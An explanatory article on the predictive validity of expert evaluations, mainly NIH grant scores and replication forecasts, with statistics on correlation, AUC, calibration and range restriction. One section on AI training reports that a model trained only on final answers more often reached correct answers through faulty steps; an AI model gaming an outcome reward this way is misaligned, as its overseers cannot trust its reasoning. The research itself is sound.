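# How well expert evaluations of plans and work predict eventual outcomes

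## What it means for a judgment to predict an outcome

Funders, journal editors, intelligence managers and investors have to judge plans and finished work before anyone knows how they will turn out. Researchers have sometimes compared those judgments with the outcomes years later, checking whether projects that reviewers liked led to much-cited papers, or whether findings that experts believed held up when someone repeated the experiment. The predictive validity of the judgments is how closely they match the outcomes. It matters most to people who have only the judgments to go on because the results will come late or never.

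NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviews grant applications. At least three scientists from a review panel write critiques, and each scores the application from 1 (best) to 9 for its likely overall impact. The panel normally discusses applications whose initial scores fall in the better half, but panels currently discuss only 30–35% because NIH has so many to review, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). After the discussion, every panel member gives a final score, and NIH averages them. Staff then consider the average alongside the critiques and the agency's priorities. NIH has moved away from paylines, the score cut-offs that used to guide funding, and now proposes to report only a broad category instead of the average, partly because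 scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability".

A panel scores a grant application years before the proposed experiments are finished. One can then ask whether the panel members agreed with each other, whether the application is good science by their standards, and whether the score predicts what the project will produce. People often confuse these questions, but evidence that answers one does not answer the other two.

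### Agreement, quality and prediction

Reliability is the extent to which independent judges, or the same judge on different occasions, agree about the same item. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between applications rather than from differences between reviewers or noise. For a single reviewer, this share ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging marks from several reviewers raises reliability because their individual quirks partly cancel. If one reviewer has reliability ρ, the mean of k reviewers has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With the three to five reviewers these funders typically used, reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65. The funder with the lowest agreement would have needed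 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability.

Hesselberg and colleagues compare unreliable review scores to a thermometer that is unusable because two readings taken moments apart differ by 3 °C. But a thermometer that always reads 3 °C too high would give perfectly consistent readings, and reviewers who share a blind spot will also agree with each other, so high reliability does not establish that a score predicts anything. Low reliability limits how well a score can predict, because its correlation with any other quantity cannot, except by chance, exceed the square root of its reliability. For a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.18, that limit is about 0.42.

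Work can be good by the judges' standards and still have a poor outcome. A careful trial of a drug that turns out not to work is good science, and a panel that praised the design made no mistake, even if few people ever cite the paper. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, report general agreement that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones, but call it uncertain whether reviewers can also identify which sound applications will produce the most.

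Whether a judgment predicts an outcome is a question of predictive validity, a term from psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual procedure, which is to give the test, obtain an independent measure of what one wants to predict, and compute the correlation between the two. The study is one of predictive validity if the second measure is taken later, and of concurrent validity if both are taken at about the same time. The paper gives the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but who may find that a block test predicts something he does care about. Similarly, a funder need not care about panel marks except for what they might predict.

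An outcome measure is the later result used to check a judgment, such as a citation count, a replication (a test of a published finding on new data) or whether an event happened. Cronbach and Meehl call it the criterion. An outcome measure is not always better than the judgment it checks. Cronbach and Meehl recall that early intelligence tests were accepted because children's scores agreed with their teachers' opinions, yet by the 1950s a psychologist who saw a high score and three complaining teachers would have trusted the score. Similarly, a low correlation between reviewers' marks and citations may mean that the reviewers judged badly, or that citations are a poor record of what they were judging.

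### Why the question arises for AI

Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they choose what to train on. Outcome-based supervision trains a system on the results of its actions, while process-based supervision trains it on judgments of its steps or plans, without using their eventual results. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer at once. A model trained only on final answers got about as many wrong as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but more of its correct answers rested on a faulty step (roughly 20% against 11%). Most long projects have no such quick check. The research lab Ought, in an essay in favour of supervising process, wrote that outcome data for tasks like policy-making or forecasting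 over decades are "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, finds that a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as the task lengthens. Developers therefore use judgments instead. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, train models to write research plans by scoring the plans against rubrics, which are lists of criteria derived from published papers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a similar method and a study in which human experts assessed the resulting plans. That study compares one judgment with another, so it does not show how the plans would have turned out. How well the score of a grader (a person who scores an AI system's reasoning, plan or output) predicts such results is a question of predictive validity.

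### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Most studies report predictive validity as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Take five projects that a panel marked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best, and suppose they went on to produce 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 papers respectively. Both lists average 3. For each project, multiply the distance of its mark from 3 by the distance of its paper count from 3, and add up the products: 2 − 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. Had the papers followed the marks exactly, the sum would have been 10. The correlation is 3/10, or 0.3. (At NIH, where low marks are good, useful scores would produce a negative correlation with output, and studies often flip the sign.)

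Squaring r gives the variance explained, the share of the spread in results that a straight-line prediction from the scores accounts for. Here it is 9%. That figure is correct, but it makes modest correlations look less useful than they are, because a funder's average gain from picking the best-scored items grows in proportion to r, not r².

Pairwise accuracy, which is easier to picture, is the share of pairs in which the item with the better score also has the better result. The five projects make ten pairs, and the marks put six of them in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

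For two normally distributed (bell-shaped) quantities, Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, showed how to get from one figure to the other:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 then correspond to about 53%, 60% and 67%. The formula has a geometric explanation. For every pair of items, take the difference in score and the difference in result. The pair is correctly ordered when both differences have the same sign. Suitably rescaled, the differences form a round cloud of points, divided by two lines through its centre, one where the scores are equal and one where the results are equal. With no correlation, the lines cross at right angles and the correctly ordered pairs fill two opposite quarters of the cloud. A correlation of r widens each of these two regions by arcsin(r). At r = 0.3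 that is about 17.5 degrees, so together they cover 215 degrees out of 360, or 60%.

*CL*, a teaching handout by Wuensch (2015), applies the formula to the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. If Joe is taller than average, there is also a 63% chance that his son is taller than average.

Real outcomes often violate the assumption. Many papers have almost no citations, while a few have thousands. For such data, the conversion is only a rough guide unless the researchers first took logarithms or used ranks. The close match in the five-project example is partly luck. The formula also can't correct a correlation that a study measured badly, such as one shrunk by range restriction because outcomes exist only for items that scored well.

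### Outcomes that either happen or do not

Some outcomes are binary, such as whether a start-up survives. For these, studies often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success was scored above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every success was scored above every failure. If three or more papers count as success in the five-project example, the projects marked 2, 4 and 5 succeeded and those marked 1 and 3 failed. The success had the higher mark in five of the six possible success–failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. If success requires at least four papers, the AUC drops to 0.5. Five projects are too few for a stable figure, but the cutoff for success can matter in larger samples too.

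Wuensch's handout gives the chance that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman as 92%, and the chance that he is heavier as 78%. A score with an AUC of 0.76 therefore separates successes from failures slightly less well than weight separates men from women.

Turning an AUC into a correlation takes two steps. The first finds d, the gap between the average score of the successes and that of the failures, in standard deviations. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, one looks up the AUC in a table of the normal distribution and multiplies the result by √2. For 0.76 the table gives 0.71, so d is about 1. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give the second step:

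r = d / √(d² + 1/(p₁p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of successes and failures. When half the cases succeed, 1/(p₁p₂) is 4, and r = 1/√5, or about 0.45.

The correlation depends heavily on the share of cases that succeed. If only one in ten succeeds, the same AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, even though the judges are just as good at telling successes from failures. The AUC does not depend on the success rate, which *The ROC area under the curve (or mean ridit) as an effect-size* lists as an advantage. Two studies with different correlations may therefore have found the same skill in fields with different success rates.

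| Correlation r | Variance explained | Pairwise accuracy, graded outcome | AUC, yes-or-no outcome, half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 65% | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% | 0.79 |

The last two columns differ because the AUC leaves out the hardest comparisons, those between two successes or two failures. A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome also has a lower maximum. McGrath and Meyer cite a limit of about 0.79 when the scores are normally distributed. So a correlation of 0.45 is a somewhat stronger result with a yes-or-no outcome than with a graded one.

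### Judgments stated as probabilities

Correlation, pairwise accuracy and AUC don't depend on the scale of the marks, so they would stay the same if a panel doubled every mark. A judge who gives probabilities can rank every case correctly and still set the probabilities too high or too low. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the findings they give a 70% chance of replicating should replicate.

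The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score splits into three parts:

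Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the events being forecast. It equals the share of events that happen times the share that do not, so it peaks at 0.25 when the split is even. Resolution is the extent to which events with different forecasts happen at different rates. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and those rates. Suppose five of ten findings replicate. A forecaster gives 80% to five findings, of which four replicate, and 20% to the other five, of which one does. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.09 (the square of the 0.3 gap between each group's rate and the overall rate), and calibration error is zero, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. A bolder forecaster who sorts the findings the same way but says 100% and 0% has the same resolution but a calibration error of 0.04, which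 raises the score to 0.20. A more cautious one who says 60% and 40% also scores 0.20.

This pattern appeared in a recent competition run by the Center for Open Science (COS), in which teams built automated methods to predict whether published claims would replicate. In the first round, claims in the top fifth of confidence scores replicated only four percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth, and none of the ten teams beat the 0.25 scored by a constant forecast of 50%. In the second round, the rates were about 78% and 33%, and all fifteen teams beat the constant forecast. In the third round, the rates were still clearly separated, at 61% and 29%, but only eight of fifteen teams beat the constant forecast. COS attributes much of the decline to poor calibration, as the most confident predictions came true much less often than stated, perhaps because teams had learned from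 earlier rounds in which more claims replicated. The third round had only 41 usable claims, and COS counted each team's best set of predictions, which makes all the figures look somewhat better. Even so, someone could have used the third-round rankings to choose which claims to trust first, although the percentages themselves were often no more accurate than a forecast of 50% for every claim.

An NIH score of 3 is not a probability, so calibration does not apply to it. Studies of panel scores can therefore test only whether better scores are associated with better outcomes.

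## How to test whether scores predict outcomes

Suppose a panel scores 1,000 proposals and the funder pays for the best 100. To test some years later whether the scores predicted how the projects turned out, the funder has to choose which score to test and how to measure outcomes, obtain outcomes for proposals across the whole range of scores, and allow for what it already knew about the applicants. Then it can compute the correlation between scores and outcomes, along with its margin of error. Obtaining the outcomes is usually the hardest step, because 900 of the proposals never became projects.

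### Fixing the judgment

The funder should store each score on the day the panel gives it, before anyone sees early results. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) separates predictions made in advance from "peeking", such as forecasting a film's total takings from its opening weekend. Peeking works well because early success tends to lead to later success, but a studio can't use it to choose which film to make. A panel that rescored projects after their first papers came out would have the same unfair advantage.

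Reviewers must also have scored the same version of the plan that was carried out. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that NIH staff negotiate with applicants after the review, which may correct a weak design or remove an unnecessary experiment. Awarded budgets and durations differed most from the requested ones when scores were poor. If a revised project does well, the poor score for the original version was not necessarily wrong.

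Scoring scales can also change over time. The machine-learning conference ICLR changed the wording attached to its scores in 2022, so *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) standardised the scores within each year before comparing them.

### Choosing the outcome measure

Suppose the funder uses citations to measure outcomes. Citations are easy to count, but Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite papers to persuade readers, and that striking results attract more citations than equally relevant small or null results.

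The funder should name its outcome measure in advance, as *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) recommends for trials of funding methods. A funder that tries 20 unrelated outcomes should expect one to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

Citation counts are so skewed that a single project with 5,000 citations can determine the correlation for all 100 projects unless the funder rescales the counts. *CiMaTe* (2024), which describes a method for predicting citations, uses log(c + 1), where c is the count, because the difference between 0 and 10 citations means more than the difference between 1,000 and 1,010. Wang uses percentiles. Both methods give less weight to rare, enormous successes, which is a drawback if the funder is looking for them.

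A harder problem arises when the decision itself affects the outcome. Money pays for experiments, so the 100 funded applicants would probably publish more than the 900 others even if the funder had chosen them at random. An award also brings prestige and further awards. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, applicants just above a funding line later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. Since the two groups had nearly the same scores, the comparison measures the effect of winning rather than the accuracy of the panel's judgment. Medicine has a similar problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes conditions under which doctors make a model's predictions come true by acting on them, so the model looks accurate while patients do worse.

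Decisions can also make good judgments look bad. If a government reinforces its border after a warning and no attack follows, the warning looks like a false alarm, even if the reinforcement deterred the attack. Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence*, a monograph on forecasting threats to national security, that one can rarely prove a forecast averted a disaster. Analysts could instead state the chance of an attack if nobody acts. But only cases where nobody acted can test such a forecast, and those are likely to be the cases where the government found the warning least convincing.

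### When only the best-scored items have outcomes

The funder can see results only for its 100 winners. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in courts: if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. The funder's winners also all have high, similar scores, and this range restriction weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes even if the panel judged well.

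To see its size, measure scores and outcomes in standard deviations, and suppose their correlation across all 1,000 proposals would be ρ = 0.40 if the funder could pay for every one. The best straight-line prediction of an outcome is then 0.40 times the score. The score accounts for ρ² = 0.16 of the variance in outcomes, and everything else accounts for 0.84. Among the winners, the slope of the line and the scatter around it stay the same, but the scores are less spread out. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, give the standard deviation of the top 10% of a normal distribution as u = 0.411 of the original. The variance that the score accounts for falls to ρ²u² = 0.027, while the other 0.84 remains. The correlation among the winners is therefore

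r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

which is 0.164/0.931, or about 0.18. The panel is as good as before, but its scores now seem to explain 3% of the variance instead of 16%.

Solving the equation for ρ gives the standard correction, known as Thorndike's formula after the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

ρ = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Here U is the standard deviation of all the scores divided by that of the winners' scores, or 1/0.411 = 2.43. With the unrounded correlation of 0.177, the formula gives 0.40.

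The formula is exact only if the relation between score and outcome is a straight line over the whole range, the scatter around the line is constant, and the funder selected on the score alone. Dunbar and Linn review what happens when these conditions fail. If the line flattens at high scores, the formula corrects too little, and if the scatter narrows there, it can correct too much. It also corrects too little when the funder selected on something merely related to the score. In one of their examples, the true correlation was 0.60, the observed one was 0.41, and the formula raised it only to 0.54. The funder can plot its 100 winners to look for a bend in the line, but it has no outcome data for the other 900, to which the formula extrapolates.

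The corrected correlation can still be far off. Lindner and Nakamura recount that Thorndike's screening test for pilots correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. For normally distributed scores, the shrinkage formula predicts a fall to about 0.34. Someone who had only the 0.18 would have corrected it to about 0.39, well short of 0.64. Chance may explain part of the gap, and so may the use of a pass-or-fail outcome.

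Personnel psychologists, who use such corrections to estimate how well hiring tests predict job performance, disagree about how much to correct. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, argued that employers had mostly hired on something other than the test under study, so Thorndike's formula corrected too little. They estimated that earlier reviews had understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, later concluded that the field had overcorrected. If employers hired on something that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, staff scores are usually at least 90% as spread out as applicants' scores, so there is little to correct. But reviewers had taken large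 corrections from studies where employers did hire on the test and applied them to all the other studies. Dropping the unjustified corrections lowered many validity estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. A funder that has kept all 1,000 scores can calculate its own U instead of using one from other studies.

Correction also magnifies chance error. With 100 winners and an observed correlation of 0.177, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.36. After correction it runs from −0.05 to 0.69, so the panel could be useless or excellent at predicting outcomes.

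### Getting outcomes for low-scored items

In some fields, rejected items still have outcomes. Authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere, for example, and the organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS conference later traced papers they had turned down. Wang did the same for 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Those with higher average scores gathered more citations than rejected papers drawn at random. The estimates cover only the 69.8% of eligible rejections whose citations Wang could verify. If many of the missing papers were never published, leaving them out introduces a new selection effect.

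When outcomes don't exist, researchers sometimes ask experts to guess them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such guesses for neurological patients when their treatment made it unclear whether they would have recovered. These guesses may be the best evidence available, but they are also expert judgments, so they may share the errors of the scores being tested.

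A better option is for the funder to support some low-scored proposals, but the way it picks them affects what the test can show. In Lindner and Nakamura's data on 39,337 NIH applications, about 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded if NIH had strictly followed the scores. But staff chose the ones they thought stood out, so these projects were probably better than others with the same scores. This is one reason for the dispute over what NIH scores predict. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test needs projects chosen at random across the full range of scores and carried out without changes based on the review.

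Existing funding lotteries rarely do this. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most, including those at the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, draw only from proposals above a quality threshold. The Research on Research Institute has announced an international study of random choice among middle-ranked proposals. These lotteries can show whether scores predict outcomes among the proposals entered in the draw, but those proposals have a narrow range of scores, so range restriction applies again.

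The invented funder could give 80 awards to its top-scored proposals and draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 920. Each lottery winner represents 46 proposals, so the funder has to give it 46 times the weight of a top-scored proposal when estimating the correlation for all 1,000. Both groups should receive the same money on the same terms, and, if possible, nobody outside the funder should know who won by lottery, since that knowledge could affect a winner's career.

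The lottery lowers the expected outcomes of funded proposals only to the extent that scores predict outcomes. The 20 proposals that lose their places, those ranked 81st to 100th, score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the lottery winners. If scores correlate with outcomes at 0.2, each swap lowers the expected outcome by about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.06 when averaged over all 100 awards.

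### Allowing for what was already known

Panels usually see an applicant's track record, so a score may predict success only because it reflects that record. Martin and colleagues describe earlier research on how widely Twitter posts spread. The user's past success was by far the most informative predictor, and once a model included it, details of the post itself added little.

Suppose the funder finds that applicants' past citations correlate at 0.40 with the outcome, exactly as the panel's scores do, and at 0.50 with the scores. The share of variance that both predictors explain together is

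R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. This gives 0.16/0.75, or 21%. Past citations alone explain 16%, so the panel adds about five percentage points. That is the relevant figure if the funder is thinking of replacing the panel with a citation count. If it only wants to know how far a score can stand in for the result, the plain correlation of 0.40 is the one to use. In neither case should it adjust for things that happen later because a project went well, such as publication in a prominent journal, since that would remove part of what the scores should predict.

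Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. This makes sense only if a lone reviewer's enthusiasm contains information that the average score misses, which was Wang's main question. Wang ranked rejected papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after removing the part of the gap that the average score predicted, and selected a number equal to 10% of that year's accepted papers. These papers did about as well as a random draw. Choosing by average score instead gave papers whose mean citation percentile was 7.75 points higher (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09).

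### Noise and luck

Even with outcomes for all 1,000 proposals, the correlation would understate how closely merit and success are related, because both measurements contain noise. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcomes)

If the panel's average score has a reliability of 0.64 and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.81, the square root of their product is 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.40 then implies an underlying correlation of 0.40/0.72, or 0.56. But the funder has to make decisions with its noisy scores, so it should correct only for noise in the outcome. Dividing 0.40 by the square root of 0.81, which is 0.9, gives 0.44. The higher figure is a limit that the funder could approach by adding raters.

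Hunter and colleagues show that if a funder selected proposals by their scores, it should correct for range restriction first and then for noise in the scores, using the reliability among all applicants. Among the winners, a weaker proposal needed a lucky score to get in, so merit and error are negatively correlated and the usual definition of reliability no longer applies.

Some of the variation in outcomes is luck that no judge could foresee. Each outcome is the sum of the best prediction anyone could have made when the panel met and a remainder unrelated to anything known at the time. Judgments made then can correlate only with the predictable part, so their correlation with outcomes cannot exceed the square root of that part's share of the variance. If 20% of the variance is predictable, the correlation can be at most √0.2, or about 0.45.

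Now suppose that the funder observes a correlation of 0.2 across all 1,000 proposals. Its scores explain 4% of the variance. Measured against perfect prediction that is very little, but it is a fifth of the 20% that anyone could have explained. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls this ratio a model's completeness. In terms of correlation, the panel reached 45% of the maximum. A panel with a correlation of 0.40 would have captured 80% of the predictable variance, leaving little for better judges to add. (Noise in the outcome measure already counts as unpredictable here, so the funder should not correct for it a second time.)

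A ceiling this low is realistic for some outcomes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a mass collaboration to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which the best models explained only about 20% of the variance in several outcomes. Martin and colleagues had far more data on Twitter posts, including how the same content had spread before, but still explained less than half of the variance.

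But the accuracy of the best model so far is only a lower bound on how well outcomes can be predicted. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling the remaining error irreducible, because what looks like luck with one set of information may be predictable with another. A panel that visits laboratories might be able to predict outcomes better than one that reads only proposals. The choice of outcome also matters, according to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), which applies the same framework to human experts and statistical models. So a funder can't assume that luck explains a weak correlation between scores and outcomes. It could test that explanation by fitting a statistical model to some of the same proposals and checking it on the rest. If the model's predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.35 and the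 panel's scores at only 0.2, the panel missed information in the proposals that helps predict outcomes.

### Planning the sample

The number of outcomes needed depends on the correlation that the funder hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it (80% power) with the usual 5% two-sided test, the number is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / C)² + 3, where C = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.2, C is 0.203 and n is about 194. The r in the formula is the correlation expected among the items with outcomes, and range restriction may already have shrunk this correlation. The last column below applies the shrinkage formula before calculating n.

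| Correlation across all proposals | Outcomes needed, random sample of all proposals | Outcomes needed, top 10% by score only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | about 4,600 |
| 0.2 | 194 | about 1,120 |
| 0.3 | 85 | about 475 |
| 0.4 | 47 | about 250 |

If the true correlation between scores and outcomes is 0.2, a funder that makes 100 awards a round and funds only its top-scored proposals would need more than 11 rounds to detect it. If the funder instead made 20 of the 100 awards by lottery, it could compare the average outcome of the lottery winners with that of the top 80, and would have about an 80% chance of detecting the correlation after three rounds.

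A trial would still have to wait for the results. Stafford and colleagues worked out what a related trial would require in a British health research programme. It would compare a lottery with the usual committee for choosing among fundable proposals, and measure the benefit to patients. To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power, the trial would need 264 funded studies. At a 20% success rate, that means 1,320 applications and about seven years of funding rounds. Research, approval and adoption would take roughly another ten years, so the final data would arrive around year 17. Several funders working together could fund enough studies sooner, but the research would take just as long to reach patients.

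## Grant review scores and later research output

The largest tests of whether expert scores predict scientific results use NIH records, because NIH keeps its scores and researchers usually acknowledge their grants in the resulting papers.

### From reviews to awards

NIH calculates an application's overall impact score by rounding the panel's average score to one decimal place and multiplying it by 10. *Grant stage indicator*, a guide from NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute (NIAID), gives the example of an average of 1.34, which becomes a score of 13. Many applications also receive a percentile, which ranks them against the others that the same panel, or study section, reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NIH's neurology institute (NINDS). A lower percentile is better. If a panel reviewed 200 applications and 24 of them, counting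 the one in question, scored at least as well as it did, its percentile is 12.

Ranking applications by percentile within each panel removes differences in how generously panels score, but it also hides differences in the quality of the applications they receive. A panel with an exceptional batch still has to place half of it below the 50th percentile. Studies that use percentiles therefore mainly test whether panels can rank the applications they review against each other.

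About half of the NIH institutes used paylines to turn the ranking into awards until NIH ended the practice in January 2026. An institute with a payline of 12 normally funded every application at the 12th percentile or better, but institutes also funded some applications that missed the payline and passed over some that met it (NIH, 2025). Even institutes without a formal payline followed the scores closely. In Lindner and Nakamura's data from 2007 and 2008, about 95% of applications in the top 10 percentiles received funding, compared with 57% between the 15th and 20th and 3% between the 35th and 40th.

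NIH's overall grant success rate was about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20%, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, an anonymous scientist's blog post (DrugMonkey, 2026). The range in which NIH funded virtually every application shrank from about the top 9% to the top 4%.

### Li and Agha's 137,215 grants

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The R01 is NIH's standard award for a single research project. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and related patents. The average review score percentile was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2. Citations varied widely, with a median of 116 per grant, a mean of 291, and a standard deviation of 574.

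They used Poisson regression, a method for counts such as papers or citations, which models proportional changes in the average:

expected outcome = exp(β × percentile + controls)

With all controls included, the coefficient on percentile score for citations was −0.0158, so each additional percentile point (a slightly worse score) was associated with about 1.6% fewer expected citations. A score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse was associated with 14.8% fewer, since exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) = 0.852.

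The controls, which Li and Agha added in stages, separate the panel's judgment from information a funder could have looked up. The table gives the drop in output associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

| Controls, each row adding to the one above | Fewer citations | Fewer publications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Study section and year, funding institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
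| Applicant's past publications and their citations | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Degrees and career stage | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| Earlier NIH grants | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

The applicant's publication record accounts for less than a quarter of the link between scores and citations, and adding the later controls changes almost nothing. Scores predicted citations about as well for applicants who had never held an NIH grant (1.43% fewer citations per percentile point) as for those who had (1.46%). That is hard to explain if panels were mostly rewarding a reputation that publication counts miss.

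Scores were most informative about rare successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year, 16.0% fewer in the top 5%, and about 14% fewer patents. Most of the difference was among the very best scores. Grants near percentile 0 each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than grants near the 10th percentile, and 0.05 is as many as the average grant produced. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. In *What does peer review know?*, a review of this literature, Clancy finds even the 0.05 difference unimpressive, because a proposal at the 10th percentile is close to an average funded one. If the panel had been very accurate, its top-scored proposals might have been ten times as likely as those to produce a top-0.1% paper, rather than twice as likely.

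Scores did not help screen out grants whose papers received few citations. Among the 1% of grants that NIH funded despite percentiles above 50, worse scores were associated with more citations. Li and Agha attribute this to staff making these rare exceptions for good reasons.

### The same data, with the opposite headline

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall analyzed the 102,740 grants in this dataset with percentiles of 20 or better. The percentile explained 0.78% of the variance in citations and distinguished grants with above-median citations from the rest with an AUC of 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

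The two results describe relationships of nearly the same strength, although they look contradictory. An r² of 0.0078 is a correlation of about 0.09. Figures in Li and Agha's supplement give about the same correlation for their full sample. In a simple linear regression, each percentile point went with 5.3 fewer citations, so one standard deviation of score went with about 54 fewer. Dividing by the standard deviation of citations, 574, gives 0.09. A drop of 14.8% from an average of 291 is about 43 citations per grant. That adds up to a lot of science across thousands of grants, at least as measured by citations, but it is much smaller than the typical difference in citations between two grants.

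Fang and colleagues restricted the range because the full data included grants with scores too poor to win funding today. Cutting the spread of scores from 10.2 points to 5.6 should have roughly halved the correlation, but it hardly changed because citations fell faster among the better scores, by 9.6 for each point worse. Li and Agha had also found a steeper fall among better scores when they checked their own results. With all the controls, each point worse went with 2.9% fewer citations among grants at the 15th percentile or better, compared with 1.6% in the full sample.

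Fang and colleagues also concluded that scores could not separate grants between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. They tested whether the grants at each percentile had significantly more citations than the grants at every worse percentile, and this held only for percentiles of 2 or better. The test is demanding, and a gentle, steady decline from the 3rd to the 20th percentile would fail it. With about 4,900 grants at each percentile and a standard deviation of about 600 citations, neighbouring groups would have to differ by about 24 citations to pass an ordinary significance test, which is more than twice the average decline per percentile. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* says the reanalysis found essentially no signal between the 2nd and 20th percentiles and cites the AUC of 0.54, but that figure includes the grants with the very best scores. The evidence supports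 the weaker claim that the signal is strongest at the very top and faint below it.

The teams may also disagree because they treated the skew in citations differently. Clancy's best guess is that Fang and colleagues got a different answer because they modelled raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited grants dominate. He prefers a proportional scale. Using raw counts can explain part of the low r², but not the low AUC, which depends only on whether a grant was above or below the median, so 130 citations count the same as 13,000. An AUC of 0.54 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, no higher than the one from raw counts.

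Fang and colleagues suspected that even this weak link partly reflected changes over time. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while paylines tightened, so more recent grants had both better scores and more citations. Fang's team could not adjust for the year of award. When Li and Agha compared only grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, the link with citations strengthened slightly, from 18.6% to 19.6%, but the link with publications weakened from 14.6% to 8.8%. The link could also reflect funding, if NIH often cuts the budgets of grants it funds despite poor scores and so reduces their output whatever their merit. But Li and Agha's estimate for citations did not change when they controlled for award size.

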